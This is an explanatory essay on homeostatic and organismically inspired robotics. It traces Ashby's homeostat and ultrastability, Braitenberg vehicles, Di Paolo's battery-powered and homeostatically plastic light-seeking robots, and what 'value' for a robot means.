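# Robots that regulate themselves: homeostasis, metabolism and the origins of value

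## What it would take for a robot's goals to be its own

Organismically inspired robotics is an approach to building robots whose behaviour depends on keeping some internal quantity within bounds, as an animal's behaviour depends on its staying alive. The name comes from *Organismically-Inspired Robotics*, a 2003 paper by Ezequiel Di Paolo, who worked on artificial life and cognitive science at the University of Sussex. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed the main idea in the 1940s and early 1950s, while trying to explain how a brain that obeys the laws of physics can produce behaviour that suits the animal. Most of the robots in this literature exist only in simulation, have a few artificial neurons and do one thing, usually moving towards a light. Their builders want to know what would have to be true of a robot for its goals to be its own, and not only its designer's.

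Di Paolo raised the question with one of the simplest robots, a Braitenberg vehicle. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of these machines as thought experiments in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One is a small cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor on each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes the wheel turn faster. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor more than the right, so the right wheel turns faster and the cart swings left, towards the lamp. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side instead, the cart swings away. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) plots the paths of both designs.

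Di Paolo asked why light means nothing to the cart, even though anyone who watches it home in on a lamp is inclined to say that it likes light. If its two sensors are swapped, the cart turns away from every lamp as reliably as it used to approach. Nothing in the cart registers this as a mistake, because it isn't one for the cart. A person in a comparable position eventually adapts. A compound microscope reverses the image, so a student who wants to centre an object that appears on the right has to push the slide still further to the right. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) described how the student is bewildered and clumsy at first but becomes co-ordinated after a few days.

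By the 1990s roboticists had partly answered this by building robots that sensed and acted in real time, in reaction against programs that reasoned about toy worlds. Each movement changed what the robot's sensors received, which in turn altered the next movement. Di Paolo argued in 2003 that a robot needs this closed loop but also something more. The Braitenberg vehicle has the loop, which explains how the cart reaches the lamp and, after the swap, how it avoids it. But the loop doesn't explain why either outcome should matter to the cart. Reaching or avoiding the lamp leaves the cart's own structure unchanged, whereas an animal that keeps moving away from its food starves.

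A biologically inspired robot copies some piece of an animal, such as an insect's gait or the layout of a retina, and its failures can be as harmless to it as the cart's. In an organismically inspired robot, the parts and behaviour keep the whole going and would fail if the whole stopped, as in an organism. A robot could be organised this way without resembling any animal. Di Paolo took this view of the organism from the philosopher Hans Jonas and from the theory of autopoiesis, which treats a living system as one that continually produces its own components and boundary.

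### Ashby's two feedback loops

Ashby defined survival in terms that an experimenter can measure. A system survives only while certain inner quantities, its *essential variables*, stay within limits. Blood pressure is an essential variable because a man soon dies if his systolic pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Hair length is not, since cutting his hair from four inches to one does him no harm. An experimenter can find the essential variables without any theory of life, by changing each variable by a large amount and watching whether the effects fade or grow until the animal has become something very different from what it was. Ashby conceded that the line between essential and other variables is not sharp, and asked only for a rough order of importance.

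On this basis Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. The definition covers what the physiologist Walter Cannon had named *homeostasis*, the processes that keep a variable within bounds despite disturbance. When blood sugar falls below about 0.07 per cent, for example, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the falling level also stimulates the appetite. The definition also covers behaviour out in the world, which Ashby saw as continuous with these internal processes. A thirsty fish only has to swallow and an antelope has to search for a river and travel to it, but both are regulating the water in their blood.

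His usual example is a kitten that meets an open fire for the first time. It may paw at the fire, stalk it, sniff at it or walk into it, or it may sit too far off and stay cold. An experienced cat settles at a distance that keeps its skin warm, moving back when the fire burns hotter and closer when it burns low. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006), a set of lecture slides on the theory, explains how the kitten comes to behave like the experienced cat in terms of a double feedback.

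One loop, the sensorimotor loop, runs between organism and environment. The kitten's movements change its position relative to the fire, which changes the heat and light that reach its senses, which change its next movements. The Braitenberg vehicle has this loop too. How the kitten responds depends on quantities in its nervous system that stay constant while the loop runs, such as the strength of a connection between two neurons. These are *parameters*, unlike the activity that passes through the connection, which is a variable. As long as the parameters stay constant, the kitten keeps the same way of behaving, however much it moves.

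The other loop runs through the essential variables. The fire heats the kitten's skin, and while skin temperature stays within its limits, the parameters stay the same. When the temperature leaves those limits, the parameters change and the kitten responds to the fire differently. The new response may not be an improvement. If it also drives the temperature out of bounds, the parameters change again, and they go on changing until some setting keeps the temperature within limits. Ashby used the name *ultrastability* for a system's capacity to change its own parameters when an essential variable leaves its bounds, and to stop when the variable returns. An ultrastable system needs no description of the right behaviour. It discards ways of behaving that drive an essential variable out of bounds and keeps the first that does not, which is why Ashby compared the process to natural selection.

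*Homeostatic Adaptive Networks* (Williams, 2006) describes two imaginary devices for controlling the temperature of a house. A thermostat turns on the heating when the house is cold and the air conditioning when it is hot. If it is wired the wrong way round, it keeps cooling a cold house. The "Trial-o-matic" picks one of the two systems at random, waits, and picks again if the temperature has not recovered. It also records what worked, so it gradually becomes efficient. It performs worse at first than a correctly wired thermostat, but it still works if its wires are crossed. Swapping the Braitenberg vehicle's sensors is like crossing the thermostat's wires, and the vehicle cannot correct the fault by trial and error as the Trial-o-matic does.

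Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test his reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose angle set a current that pushed on the other three. Stepping switches determined the strength and direction of these influences, using values from a table of random numbers. There were four switches with 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations. A switch stepped to a new position only while its magnet was far from the centre. When a combination made the magnets accelerate away from the centre, the switches started stepping. They stopped when a combination brought the magnets back to the centre and made them actively resist displacement.

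Di Paolo pointed out to his students that if an animal can survive when an essential variable leaves its bounds, it is unclear in what sense the variable was essential. One repair is to let the limit that triggers change lie well inside the limit that kills. Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010) read the theory this way in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*. They treat too little oxygen in the blood as lethal, while heat on the skin may represent only an approaching threat. That works for the kitten, whose burns can lead to something worse. It creates a problem for robots, because if the variable that triggers change need not be one the system can die of, a designer may choose any variable. The homeostat, for example, was ultrastable, but it did not cease to exist if a magnet swung too far. Its *viability*, the condition of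 having its essential variables within the bounds that let it continue to exist, was never in question.

### Who sets the standard

Most robots that learn get their standard of success from outside. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a rule that turns events into a number, the reward, and the robot adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. For example, a designer can make a robot seek light by rewarding it for being near a lamp, or avoid light by reversing the sign of that reward.

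Ashby considered and rejected a similar idea, that adaptive behaviour means responding correctly to a stimulus. This definition presupposes an experimenter who delivers the stimulus, whereas a free animal and its environment act on each other all the time. It also makes "correctly" mean only what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. The limits of the essential variables do not depend on anyone's opinion. They follow from the species, and anyone can discover them by experiment.

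A robot can pursue a goal without the goal being its own. Ashby considered even a pendulum goal-seeking, since it swings back towards the centre whichever way one pushes it. A thermostat seeks the temperature set on its dial in the same sense, and he could see no difference in behaviour between a gun with a human crew and an automatic one that corrects its aim using radar echoes from its own bursting shells. All of these machines reduce an error that someone else has defined.

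Still, the distinction between an essential variable and a reward is not sharp, because a designer can compute a reward from the robot's inner state and can choose an essential variable as arbitrarily as any reward. Ashby's scheme has an advantage when the system really does perish outside the limits, because the standard then has a source other than the designer's choice. Even then, survival may be too narrow a standard. Ashby himself asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He found the question hard and defended his definition mainly for simpler creatures.

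### Light-seeking robots and how researchers make them

Nearly all the experiments in this field use *phototaxis*, movement towards a light. The task is simple enough for a researcher to analyse everything that happens in the robot, and it is easy to disrupt by swapping the left and right sensors. This swap, called *sensor inversion*, is like giving a person reversing goggles, and it causes a controller that previously found the light to miss it.

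Braitenberg wired his vehicles by hand, on paper. Researchers in this tradition usually prefer *evolutionary robotics*, which designs controllers by repeated selection and variation. They start with a population of random controllers, let each one drive a robot, score the result with a *fitness function*, and replace low scorers with altered copies of high scorers. Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics* separates the engineering use of the method from its use in cognitive science and biology. In *Evolutionary Robotics* (2005), Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues say the method appeals to scientists because it generates whole sensorimotor systems with few preconceptions, or at least with preconceptions that the researcher controls. The researcher specifies what the robot should achieve, but not how the controller achieves it.

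Santos and colleagues simulated a disc-shaped robot 8 units across, with two motors and two light sensors set about 120 degrees apart. A sensor's reading is one divided by the square root of its distance from the lamp, so it is 0.5 at 4 units and 0.1 at 100. It drops to zero when the robot's body blocks the light. The lamp appears between 40 and 80 units away. A list of 36 numbers specifies each controller, and the population holds 100 such lists. In every 250-second period, half the score depends on approaching the lamp and half on keeping the simulated neurons' activity within a set range. A controller's overall score is the lowest from its eight trials.

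Santos and colleagues swapped the robots' sensors in every other period, and wanted robots that would fail under the swap at first and cope with it later. Their fitness function therefore lowered a controller's score for reaching the lamp with swapped sensors in the first half of its life, and raised it for the same behaviour in the second half, although the lamp had become no better for the robot. The score is not strictly a reward, because it guides the selection of controllers and never reaches the robot during its lifetime. But like a reward it comes from outside the robot, so it bears on whether the robot's goals are its own. Nearly every robot in this literature has a controller selected using such a score.

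The controller is often a *continuous-time recurrent neural network*, or CTRNN: a small network of simulated neurons with feedback connections, which differential equations describe. In the version that Santos and colleagues used there are three neurons, and each neuron *i* obeys

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + Σₖ sₖᵢ Iₖ

with the output

zᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(yᵢ + bᵢ))).

The neuron's state, yᵢ, is roughly its level of activation, and dyᵢ/dt is the rate at which that state is changing. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds and could evolve to any value from 0.4 to 4. The term −yᵢ is a leak that makes a neuron with no input drift back towards zero, losing about 63 per cent of its activation in each period of length τᵢ. The sum over *j* adds up the outputs zⱼ of all the neurons, including neuron *i* itself, each multiplied by wⱼᵢ, the strength of the connection from neuron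 *j* to neuron *i*. These strengths range from −8 to 8; positive ones excite the neuron and negative ones inhibit it. The sum over *k* adds the sensor readings Iₖ, each multiplied by a sensor strength sₖᵢ. The formula for zᵢ converts the state into an output between 0 and 1. The bias bᵢ shifts the curve so that the output is one half when yᵢ equals −bᵢ, where it is also most sensitive to changes in yᵢ.

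Because the connections form loops, the network's output depends on its recent past as well as on the present light, and the same light reading can lead to different movements. Ashby's theory can be applied to the equation by treating the states yᵢ as variables and the connection strengths, time constants and biases as parameters. In a plain CTRNN, the parameters keep their evolved values for the robot's whole life, so the robot has only a sensorimotor loop, like the Braitenberg vehicle. If the network also has *plasticity*, meaning that its connection strengths can change during the robot's lifetime, and some inner variable switches that plasticity on and off, the robot has a second feedback loop.

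### Three kinds of stability

The word "stable" has three meanings in these experiments, and arguments go wrong when they confuse them. *Homeostatic stability*, Ashby's sense, means that a variable stays within bounds, even if it wanders or oscillates inside them. *Behavioural stability* means that a pattern of behaviour persists or recovers when something disturbs the robot's body, sensors or surroundings, as when a robot finds its way to the lamp again after a sensor inversion. *Lyapunov stability*, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is a property of a state of a dynamical system. A resting state is Lyapunov stable if the system stays close to it for all time after starting close enough. In the most familiar case, the system also returns to that state after a small push, as a marble does at the bottom of a bowl.

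Santos and colleagues use a simple picture to show that a system can be homeostatically stable without being Lyapunov stable. A fence surrounds two valleys separated by a ridge. A ball balanced on the ridge is homeostatically stable because it is inside the fence, but it is not Lyapunov stable because the slightest push sends it down one side or the other. A system can also be Lyapunov stable without being homeostatically stable. A dead rat stays at room temperature and drifts back to it if somebody warms the body a little, but that temperature is far outside the limits a living rat requires.

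Behavioural stability is also independent of stability inside the network. The robots that Santos and colleagues evolved reached the lamp reliably, although their networks never settled into a resting state, because each movement changed the sensor readings and so shifted the state towards which the network was heading. Conversely, a robot could turn on the spot, nowhere near the lamp, with every neuron well inside its bounds. The definitions therefore don't guarantee that a robot which restores its inner stability will also restore its behaviour. If the two go together in a particular robot, something about how that robot came to be must have linked them.

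### What "value" means here

In this literature, *value* means things being better or worse for the agent itself. The fire is good for the kitten at one distance and bad at another because of what it does to the kitten, whereas no distance from the lamp is good or bad for the Braitenberg vehicle. Value in this sense does not require feelings and has nothing to do with morality. It is also different from the "value systems" that some roboticists build, which are separate parts of a controller that score what happens and use the score to guide learning.

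The word "itself" is the hard part of the definition. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asked what makes an encounter with the world meaningful for a robot, and argued that the answer depends on the agent's identity. On his account, an agent is a network of processes that depend on one another to continue, and it regulates its dealings with the world in light of that dependence. He also asked whether a habit might have such an identity, in addition to that of the living body. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for the agent's standards in the organisation of its behaviour, so an error is a failure of co-ordination within or between the agent's own goals and ways of acting. On both accounts, an agent with nothing to lose has no values, though they differ on what an agent has to lose.

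That leaves the practical problem of making a robot's behaviour depend on its inner stability. As late as 2006, Di Paolo remarked that there were not many ultrastable robots around, but researchers have since tried several routes, including a battery level that changes how the controller works, neurons that regulate their own activity, and a simulated metabolism. Once such a robot works, there is also a problem of interpretation. Its recovery from a disturbance might show that something is at stake for the robot, or only that a designer has built a standard of success into the robot's internal workings.

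## Letting a battery level change how the robot behaves

The most direct way to make a robot's behaviour depend on an inner state is to give it one quantity to keep within bounds and change its controller at random whenever that quantity strays. Di Paolo simulated such a robot for *Organismically-Inspired Robotics*, using battery charge as the quantity. He took the design almost unchanged from Ashby's homeostat, and the homeostat's failures are a good guide to the robot's.

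### The homeostat as hardware

Time's *Science* reported that the homeostat resembled four storage batteries in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each, and that Ashby considered it the closest anyone had come to a synthetic human brain. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby used it more modestly, to test whether a real machine would behave as his argument about ultrastability required. Until then, the argument had been purely logical.

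A wire on each magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at either end, so the voltage the wire picked up depended on where the magnet pointed. An electronic valve converted this voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre. The current flowed to four coils, one to turn each magnet, including the magnet it came from. At the entrance to each coil, a commutator set the current's direction and a potentiometer set its strength. The sixteen coils therefore had thirty-two settings, which together determined whether a displaced magnet would return to the centre or swing further away.

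The homeostat was an ordinary machine while Ashby chose its settings by hand, and became ultrastable when stepping switches changed them automatically. A switch started stepping only when its magnet was about 45 degrees from the centre, and a timer limited it to one step every two or three seconds.

The simplest demonstration used a single unit whose current fed back to its own magnet. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it returned. He then reversed the connection, which drove the magnet outwards. The magnet passed 45 degrees, the switch stepped, and the first new value happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three values failed before a fourth worked. With two units running, he reversed the effect of the first magnet on the second, and the switch settled on a value that reversed the effect of the second on the first. Ashby compared this to a rat that has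 learned to find food down the right fork of a maze and then has to find it down the left.

A further test is more impressive because Ashby had not thought of it when he built the homeostat. He tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made a stable three-unit arrangement unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached values that made it stable again. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable once more, which showed that the homeostat had adapted to the fibre.

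### A thousand simulated homeostats

Williams rebuilt the homeostat as a computer program, which let him measure how often and how fast it settled. Each simulated unit has an output between 0 and 1. The unit multiplies every unit's output, including its own, by a connection strength between 0 and 1, then adds up the results. A *transfer function*, a graph made of straight segments, converts the total into the unit's own output. In the standard set-up, an output between 0.4 and 0.6 counts as within bounds. While a unit is out of bounds, the program keeps drawing new random values for either the strengths of its incoming connections or the points that fix the shape of its transfer function, depending on the version of the program.

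In one run, four units that could redraw their transfer functions all settled within bounds in under fifty time steps. In a comparable run where the units changed their connection strengths instead, two were in bounds almost from the start and a third got there later, but the fourth never did. Its fixed transfer function could not give an output between 0.4 and 0.6, so it kept drawing new connection strengths indefinitely. Random change can find a solution only if some setting of the adjustable parameters is one, and a designer decides which parameters are adjustable.

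Williams then ran 1,000 homeostats of each type. With changing transfer functions, nearly all had every unit in bounds after about thirty steps. With changing connection strengths, they took much longer, and many never settled, for the reason just given. Larger networks were less likely to have all their units in bounds at any given time. The width of the permitted range had a stronger effect than network size, and homeostats settled much more readily when the range ran from 0.2 to 0.8. With changing transfer functions, individual units did slightly better in a network of fifty than in one of four. Williams explains that each neighbour supplies a smaller share of a unit's input in a large network, so a change in one neighbour disturbs the unit less.

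To test recovery from disturbance, Williams added a random amount between 0 and 2 to the input of one unit in a network of four, and changed the amount every 25 steps. At first the unit's output often left its bounds and sometimes pushed other units out of theirs, setting off a cascade of parameter changes. The unit eventually developed a transfer function that kept its output in bounds whatever amount Williams added. Networks also adapted when all four units received a random or smoothly oscillating input at once.

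The same ability made the simulated homeostat a poor controller. Williams required one unit to give an output between 0.7 and 0.8 when an outside signal was high, and between 0.2 and 0.3 when it was low, while the other units stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The network managed this if the output unit received the signal directly. If the signal had to pass through the other units first, the task became extremely difficult, because those units had adapted to keep their outputs steady and so passed on very little of the signal. A robot's controller has to carry information from sensors to motors, which it can't do if every part keeps its output steady. Di Paolo's battery robot avoids the problem by regulating something outside the path from sensors to motors.

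### A robot that runs on light

Four curves link the robot's two light sensors to its two motors, one for each pairing of sensor and motor. Each curve gives the motor's response to every level of activation in the sensor, and consists of straight segments, like the transfer functions of the simulated homeostat. Braitenberg's simplest vehicles always speed up in brighter light, but these curves can rise, fall or bend. Some combinations take the robot towards a lamp, others take it away, and others make it circle or stand still.

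Light on the sensors charges the battery. If *E* is the charge and *S* is the mean activation of the two sensors, then

2500 dE/dt = −E + 10S.

The term −E is a leak, like the one in the equation for a CTRNN's neurons, and 10S is the charge gained from light. If S stays constant, the charge settles at E = 10S, where gain and leak balance. Holding the charge at its lower bound of 2 therefore requires a mean activation of 0.2, only 2 per cent of the level at which the sensors saturate (10).

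The curves are the robot's parameters, and they change randomly only while the battery charge is out of bounds. The robot has no information about which curve is causing the problem or in which direction to change it.

When the sensors are saturated, the charge rises towards 100 and takes 2500 × ln(98/90), or about 213 time units, to go from 2 to 10. In darkness it decays towards zero and takes 2500 × ln 5, or about 4,020 time units, to fall from 10 to 2. Each lamp stays lit for 100 time units before another replaces it somewhere else, so recharging takes about as long as two lamps and draining about as long as forty.

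That standard is lenient. If a robot saturated its sensors for the whole duration of one lamp in every twenty and spent the other nineteen in total darkness, its charge would cycle between about 3.3 and 7.1, and its curves would never change. The equation also does not include how the light reaches the sensors, so driving straight to a lamp and spiralling in on it can work equally well. Phototaxis appears in this robot because it is a dependable way of getting light, and the charging equation links inner stability to good behaviour. Di Paolo chose the bound of 2 and wrote that equation, but he did not have to specify the movements that satisfy it.

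In the main run, the robot encountered 20,000 lamps one after another, and Di Paolo swapped its sensors halfway through. Before the swap, random changes produced a set of curves that took the robot to the lamps and kept the battery charged. After the swap, those curves no longer worked and the charge fell, until further random changes led the robot back to the lamps and the charge recovered. Exchanging the two curves that feed each motor would always correct a swap exactly. Random changes are unlikely to produce that exact solution, but any set of curves that brings in enough light will work.

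The robot responds slowly to the swap. If it began to flee into darkness with a charge of 10, it could miss about forty lamps in a row before any curve changed. During that time it would behave exactly like the Braitenberg vehicle with its sensors swapped. The only difference between the two machines would be the robot's falling battery charge, which doesn't affect its movements until the charge reaches the bound.

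In another run, Di Paolo swapped the sensors each time a new lamp appeared, and the robot coped with this too. The battery is far too slow to rebuild the curves every 100 time units, so a single set of curves had to work for both sensor arrangements. Ashby had seen the equivalent in his machine. When he reversed one connection from time to time, the switches kept stepping until they reached values that made the machine stable with the connection either way round, and then they stopped.

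The homeostat's switch began stepping within seconds of a magnet passing 45 degrees, so settings that failed in one of the two arrangements could not last. The robot's battery, however, averages over dozens of lamps. Curves that worked with only one arrangement of the sensors would still bring the robot to every second lamp, and the charge gained there could easily make up for the lamps it missed. A charge that stays within its bounds is therefore not enough to show that the robot has found one way of moving that suits both arrangements. One has to look at its paths to establish that.

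### Setting the bound, the steps and the speed

The robot's designer can make the bound hard or soft. With a hard bound, the curves stay fixed while the charge is above it and change at the full rate below it. With a soft bound, change becomes more likely the further the charge has fallen. The choice matters because the curves keep changing until the battery has recovered, so the robot can find good curves and then lose them. If the sensors saturate, even a completely flat battery gets back to 2 in about 51 time units, half the life of one lamp. But curves that bring in a mean activation of 0.5, which is enough to hold the charge at 5, need about 720 time units to raise it from 1 to 2. Frequent changes under a hard bound would alter these curves long before the battery recovered. The curves are more likely to survive under a soft bound, because changes become rarer as the charge approaches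 the limit.

The size of the random steps involves a similar compromise. A single large step can switch the robot from fleeing lamps to approaching them, but it can just as easily destroy an arrangement that was nearly good enough. Small steps keep most of what already works, but the robot takes a long time to find a useful arrangement if it starts far from one.

Ashby described the same problem with the interval between trials. If trials follow one another too quickly, there is no time to see whether one has succeeded, and if a bad trial lasts too long, it may do serious damage. He addressed this with the homeostat's timer, and the time constant of the robot's battery partly serves the same purpose. With a time constant of 250 instead of 2,500, the charge would drain from 10 to 2 within about four lamps, and a short run of bad luck could cause a good controller to start changing. With 25,000,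 a robot that had stopped working would miss about four hundred lamps before anything happened.

The bound also has to be set where crossing it gives warning of harm. To show what happens otherwise, Ashby described a seven-year-old girl who was healthy but could not feel pain. Her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Even a well-placed bound does not help if the danger arrives all at once. Ashby imagined a homeostat in which one position of the magnets would release a powerful spring and drag them from the centre. Nothing in the machine would make it avoid that position. A battery suits this method of adaptation because it runs down gradually. The method would not stop a robot from driving off a cliff if the robot crossed the bound only once it was falling.

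### How long a blind search takes

Di Paolo identified two problems with the battery robot. There is no limit on how long it may take to adapt, and it may lose earlier adaptations when it does. Both problems result from random search, and Ashby had devoted several chapters to them.

When the homeostat adapted to a second environment, it completely lost its adaptation to the first. If Ashby then restored the first environment, it had to start again from scratch. A child, by contrast, can learn two times three without forgetting two times two. The homeostat also did not improve gradually, as a puppy does when it becomes steadier on its legs. In the single-unit demonstration, three trials achieved nothing and the fourth succeeded completely.

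A machine can keep its old adaptations by finding settings that suit every environment at once, as the homeostat did when Ashby kept reversing a connection, but Ashby calculated that a random search for such settings soon takes too long as environments are added. Suppose a random setting has one chance in ten of being stable in any given environment, independently of the others, and the machine takes one second on average to find a setting for a single environment. For *N* environments it then needs 10ᴺ/10 seconds. Three environments take about a minute and a half, and twenty take 3.2 billion centuries. The robot whose sensors Di Paolo swapped at every lamp had only two arrangements to deal with.

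The number of variables has the same effect as the number of environments. Ashby imagined a system of a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second. If all of them must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they become stable one after another, and each then stays stable, his formula gives 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour. If they all search independently at the same time and stay stable once they succeed, it gives on the order of two seconds, and waiting for the slowest of the thousand raises this only to about eleven. (The book prints eight minutes and half a second for the last two cases, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Crystals form in a solution for the same reason. Billions of molecules would never fall into position simultaneously, but each one can join a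 crystal that has already begun to grow.

This helps to explain why Williams's networks of fifty units could settle in about thirty steps. A simulated unit stops changing as soon as its own output is within bounds, whatever the other units are doing. A change in a neighbour may push it out of bounds again, but in a large network each neighbour has little influence. The search is therefore much closer to a thousand variables settling separately than to a thousand that must all settle in the same second.

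As an example of complete separation, Ashby cited an experiment in which George Parker offered a sea anemone scraps of meat alternating with filter paper soaked in meat juice, always on one side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials, that side took the meat and rejected the paper, but the other side still accepted both and had to learn separately. An animal made entirely of such independent parts would adapt quickly and keep what it had learned, but its parts could not work together. A learner driver has to coordinate hands and eyes to keep the car on the road, but also has to stop gear changes from affecting the steering, as they do to an alarming degree at first.

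Ashby's remedy was a *multistable* system, made of many small ultrastable systems that are connected only some of the time. The variables that join these subsystems stay constant for long periods, and a variable transmits no influence while it is constant. The subsystems on either side of it then adapt separately, and they adapt to each other when it becomes active. Each subsystem changes its parameters only when its own variables leave their bounds. An old adaptation survives a new one if constant variables separate the variables the old one uses from the parameters the new one alters. The time needed to find stability depends roughly on how many variables are active together, no longer on the total number.

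The battery robot has no such divisions. One charge governs the whole controller, so when it falls too low, a curve that works well is as likely to change as one that doesn't. This is workable with four curves and one task, but Williams doubted that it would work for complex tasks and expected those to need a more directed search. Williams still saw merit in the random version as a worst case, because it requires no assumptions about how a nervous system finds its settings. If even random changes can restore the behaviour, the success does not depend on a clever learning rule. To divide the controller as Ashby proposed, a builder would have to give the robot several inner variables, each with its own bounds and each able to change only its own part of the controller.

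## Letting each neuron regulate its own activity

Three years before the battery robot, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo simulated a robot with many internal quantities. Each neuron's activity has its own bounds, and when it leaves them, only the connections into that neuron change. The robot was a model of how people get used to goggles that reverse what they see.

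### People in reversing goggles

In the 1890s the American psychologist George Stratton wore goggles that rotated his view by 180 degrees. His main experiment lasted eight days. At first everything looked upside down, and his co-ordination was so poor that manual tasks were easier with his eyes shut. By the last two days the conflict between eye and hand had faded. *Visual adaptation*, which reviews this and later experiments, concludes that people adapt to a visual distortion by being active while they experience it.

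Ivo Kohler, who ran longer experiments at Innsbruck in the mid-twentieth century, found that adaptation is piecemeal. After some weeks in goggles that swapped left and right, one of his subjects saw cars driving on the correct side of the road while their number plates still appeared in mirror writing. In *The Behavioral Basis of Perception* (1962), the psychologist J. G. Taylor reported that people in reversing spectacles also relearned activities one by one, so someone who could walk about safely might still be unable to ride a bicycle. Taylor explained this with Ashby's theory, in which the parts of a multistable system can adapt separately. Santos and colleagues describe Di Paolo's robot as a minimal replication of Taylor's experiment.

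People adapt within minutes to prisms that shift the whole scene sideways, but take weeks to adapt to a scene with left and right reversed. Lillicrap, Moreno-Briseño, Diaz and colleagues (2013), in *Adapting to inversion of the visual field*, attribute the difference to the sign of the correction needed. Someone whose throw lands to the right of the target aims further left next time, which works if the scene has shifted. If the scene is reversed, the same correction makes the next throw worse, so the thrower has to change the rule for correcting errors as well as the aim.

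Di Paolo's robot avoids this problem because it doesn't correct errors. Its connections change only because neurons have become too active or too quiet, and no signal in the controller measures how far the robot is from the lamp or on which side it has missed.

### The four rules of change

The robot has a round body with two widely spaced light sensors, and its controller is a CTRNN with eight neurons. Each neuron has a *homeostatic region*, a range of activity within which its incoming connections do not change. The firing rate takes the place of Ashby's essential variable, although leaving the region does not directly harm the robot.

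A *facilitation function*, *p*, turns plasticity on and off. It is zero while the neuron's activity is inside the region. Outside, it grows in proportion to the distance from the region's edge, with one sign if the neuron is too active and the opposite sign if it is too quiet. Each connection from a neuron *j* to a neuron *i* then follows one of four rules:

- Rule 0: Δwⱼᵢ = δ ηⱼᵢ pᵢ zⱼ zᵢ
- Rule 1: Δwⱼᵢ = δ ηⱼᵢ pᵢ (zⱼ − z°ⱼᵢ) zᵢ
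- Rule 2: Δwⱼᵢ = δ ηⱼᵢ pᵢ zⱼ (zᵢ − z°ⱼᵢ)
- Rule 3: Δwⱼᵢ = 0

Here Δwⱼᵢ is the change in the connection's strength per unit of time, and zⱼ and zᵢ are the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons. The facilitation pᵢ belongs to the receiving neuron, so the sender's bounds do not affect this change. The learning rate ηⱼᵢ can be positive or negative, and the damping factor δ shrinks as the strength nears the limits of its permitted range. The threshold z°ⱼᵢ shifts in proportion to the connection's current strength.

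Rule 0 is *Hebbian*, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Under rule 1, the direction of change depends on whether the sending neuron is firing above or below the threshold, and under rule 2, it depends on whether the receiving neuron is. A connection with rule 3 keeps its starting strength throughout the robot's life. Evolution selects a rule, a learning rate and a starting strength for each connection separately.

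To illustrate an update, suppose that the homeostatic region covers values of yᵢ + bᵢ from −2 to 2, which correspond to firing rates from about 0.12 to 0.88, and that *p* rises from 0 at the upper edge to 1 when yᵢ + bᵢ reaches 4. A connection follows rule 0, with a learning rate of −0.5 and a strength *w* of 4 on a scale from −8 to 8. Let δ be 1 − |w|/8, which is 0.5 here, and let the sending neuron fire at 0.8.

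If the receiving neuron fires at 0.7, it is inside its region, so *p* is zero and the strength stays at 4 however active the sender is. If the receiver's yᵢ + bᵢ rises to 3, its firing rate becomes 0.95 and *p* becomes 0.5. The strength then changes by 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or −0.095 per unit of time, so it falls from 4 to 3.981 in a simulation step of 0.2 units. The receiver gets slightly less excitation, and if the process continues, it drifts back towards its region.

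The neuron drifts back only because the learning rate is negative. With a rate of +0.5, the connection would grow stronger and push the neuron further out. The rules don't fix the sign of the learning rate, so evolution has to find the one that helps. The effects of the threshold rules are harder to predict. Under rule 1, with a threshold of 0.75, the change in the example would be sixteen times smaller, and it would reverse if the sending neuron's firing rate dropped to 0.6.

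### Selection, testing and recovery

Di Paolo evolved the controllers on series of six lamps, which appeared one at a time. Fitness depended on how much a robot reduced its distance to each lamp, how long it stayed close, and the average proportion of its neurons that stayed inside their homeostatic regions. He never swapped the sensors during evolution, so in this respect the experiment is stricter than the later one by Santos and colleagues, whose fitness function directly rewarded recovery.

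A controller that copes with six lamps may still fail on the sixtieth, because slow changes in its connections can add up. Di Paolo therefore tested the evolved robots on several hundred lamps and selected those that kept finding them. He then swapped the left and right sensors of these stable robots and let them run.

The robots lost their phototaxis at once, and in most cases the neurons then left their homeostatic regions and the connections began to change. About half of the stable controllers eventually recovered phototaxis with the sensors still swapped. Recovery took roughly ten to a hundred times as long as a single behaviour such as approaching a lamp. Robots also recovered after large changes to the strength of their sensors or motors, including changes to only one side of the body.

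Williams reports that a robot's recovery time rose in proportion to its age when its sensors were swapped. This is odd because age should make no difference if the connections stay fixed while the robot behaves well. Neurons probably strayed outside their regions occasionally even in normal conditions, and each time they did, the connections moved a little further from where they had started.

Di Paolo suggests that the robot recovers because evolution links phototaxis to inner stability. While a robot drives towards a lamp, its sensors receive a typical pattern of light, and selection favours networks whose neurons stay in bounds under that pattern. After the swap the robot turns away and the pattern changes. This can drive neurons out of bounds, and their connections then change until they are stable again. If the neurons can be stable only under something like the old pattern of light,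 the connections will keep changing until the robot approaches lamps again.

The last step is the weakest, because the score rewards neurons for being stable while the robot finds lamps but doesn't penalise them for being stable while it does something useless. The neurons can therefore become stable again without the robot finding lamps again. Half of the stable controllers did not recover, so any link evolution creates between stability and behaviour is far from reliable.

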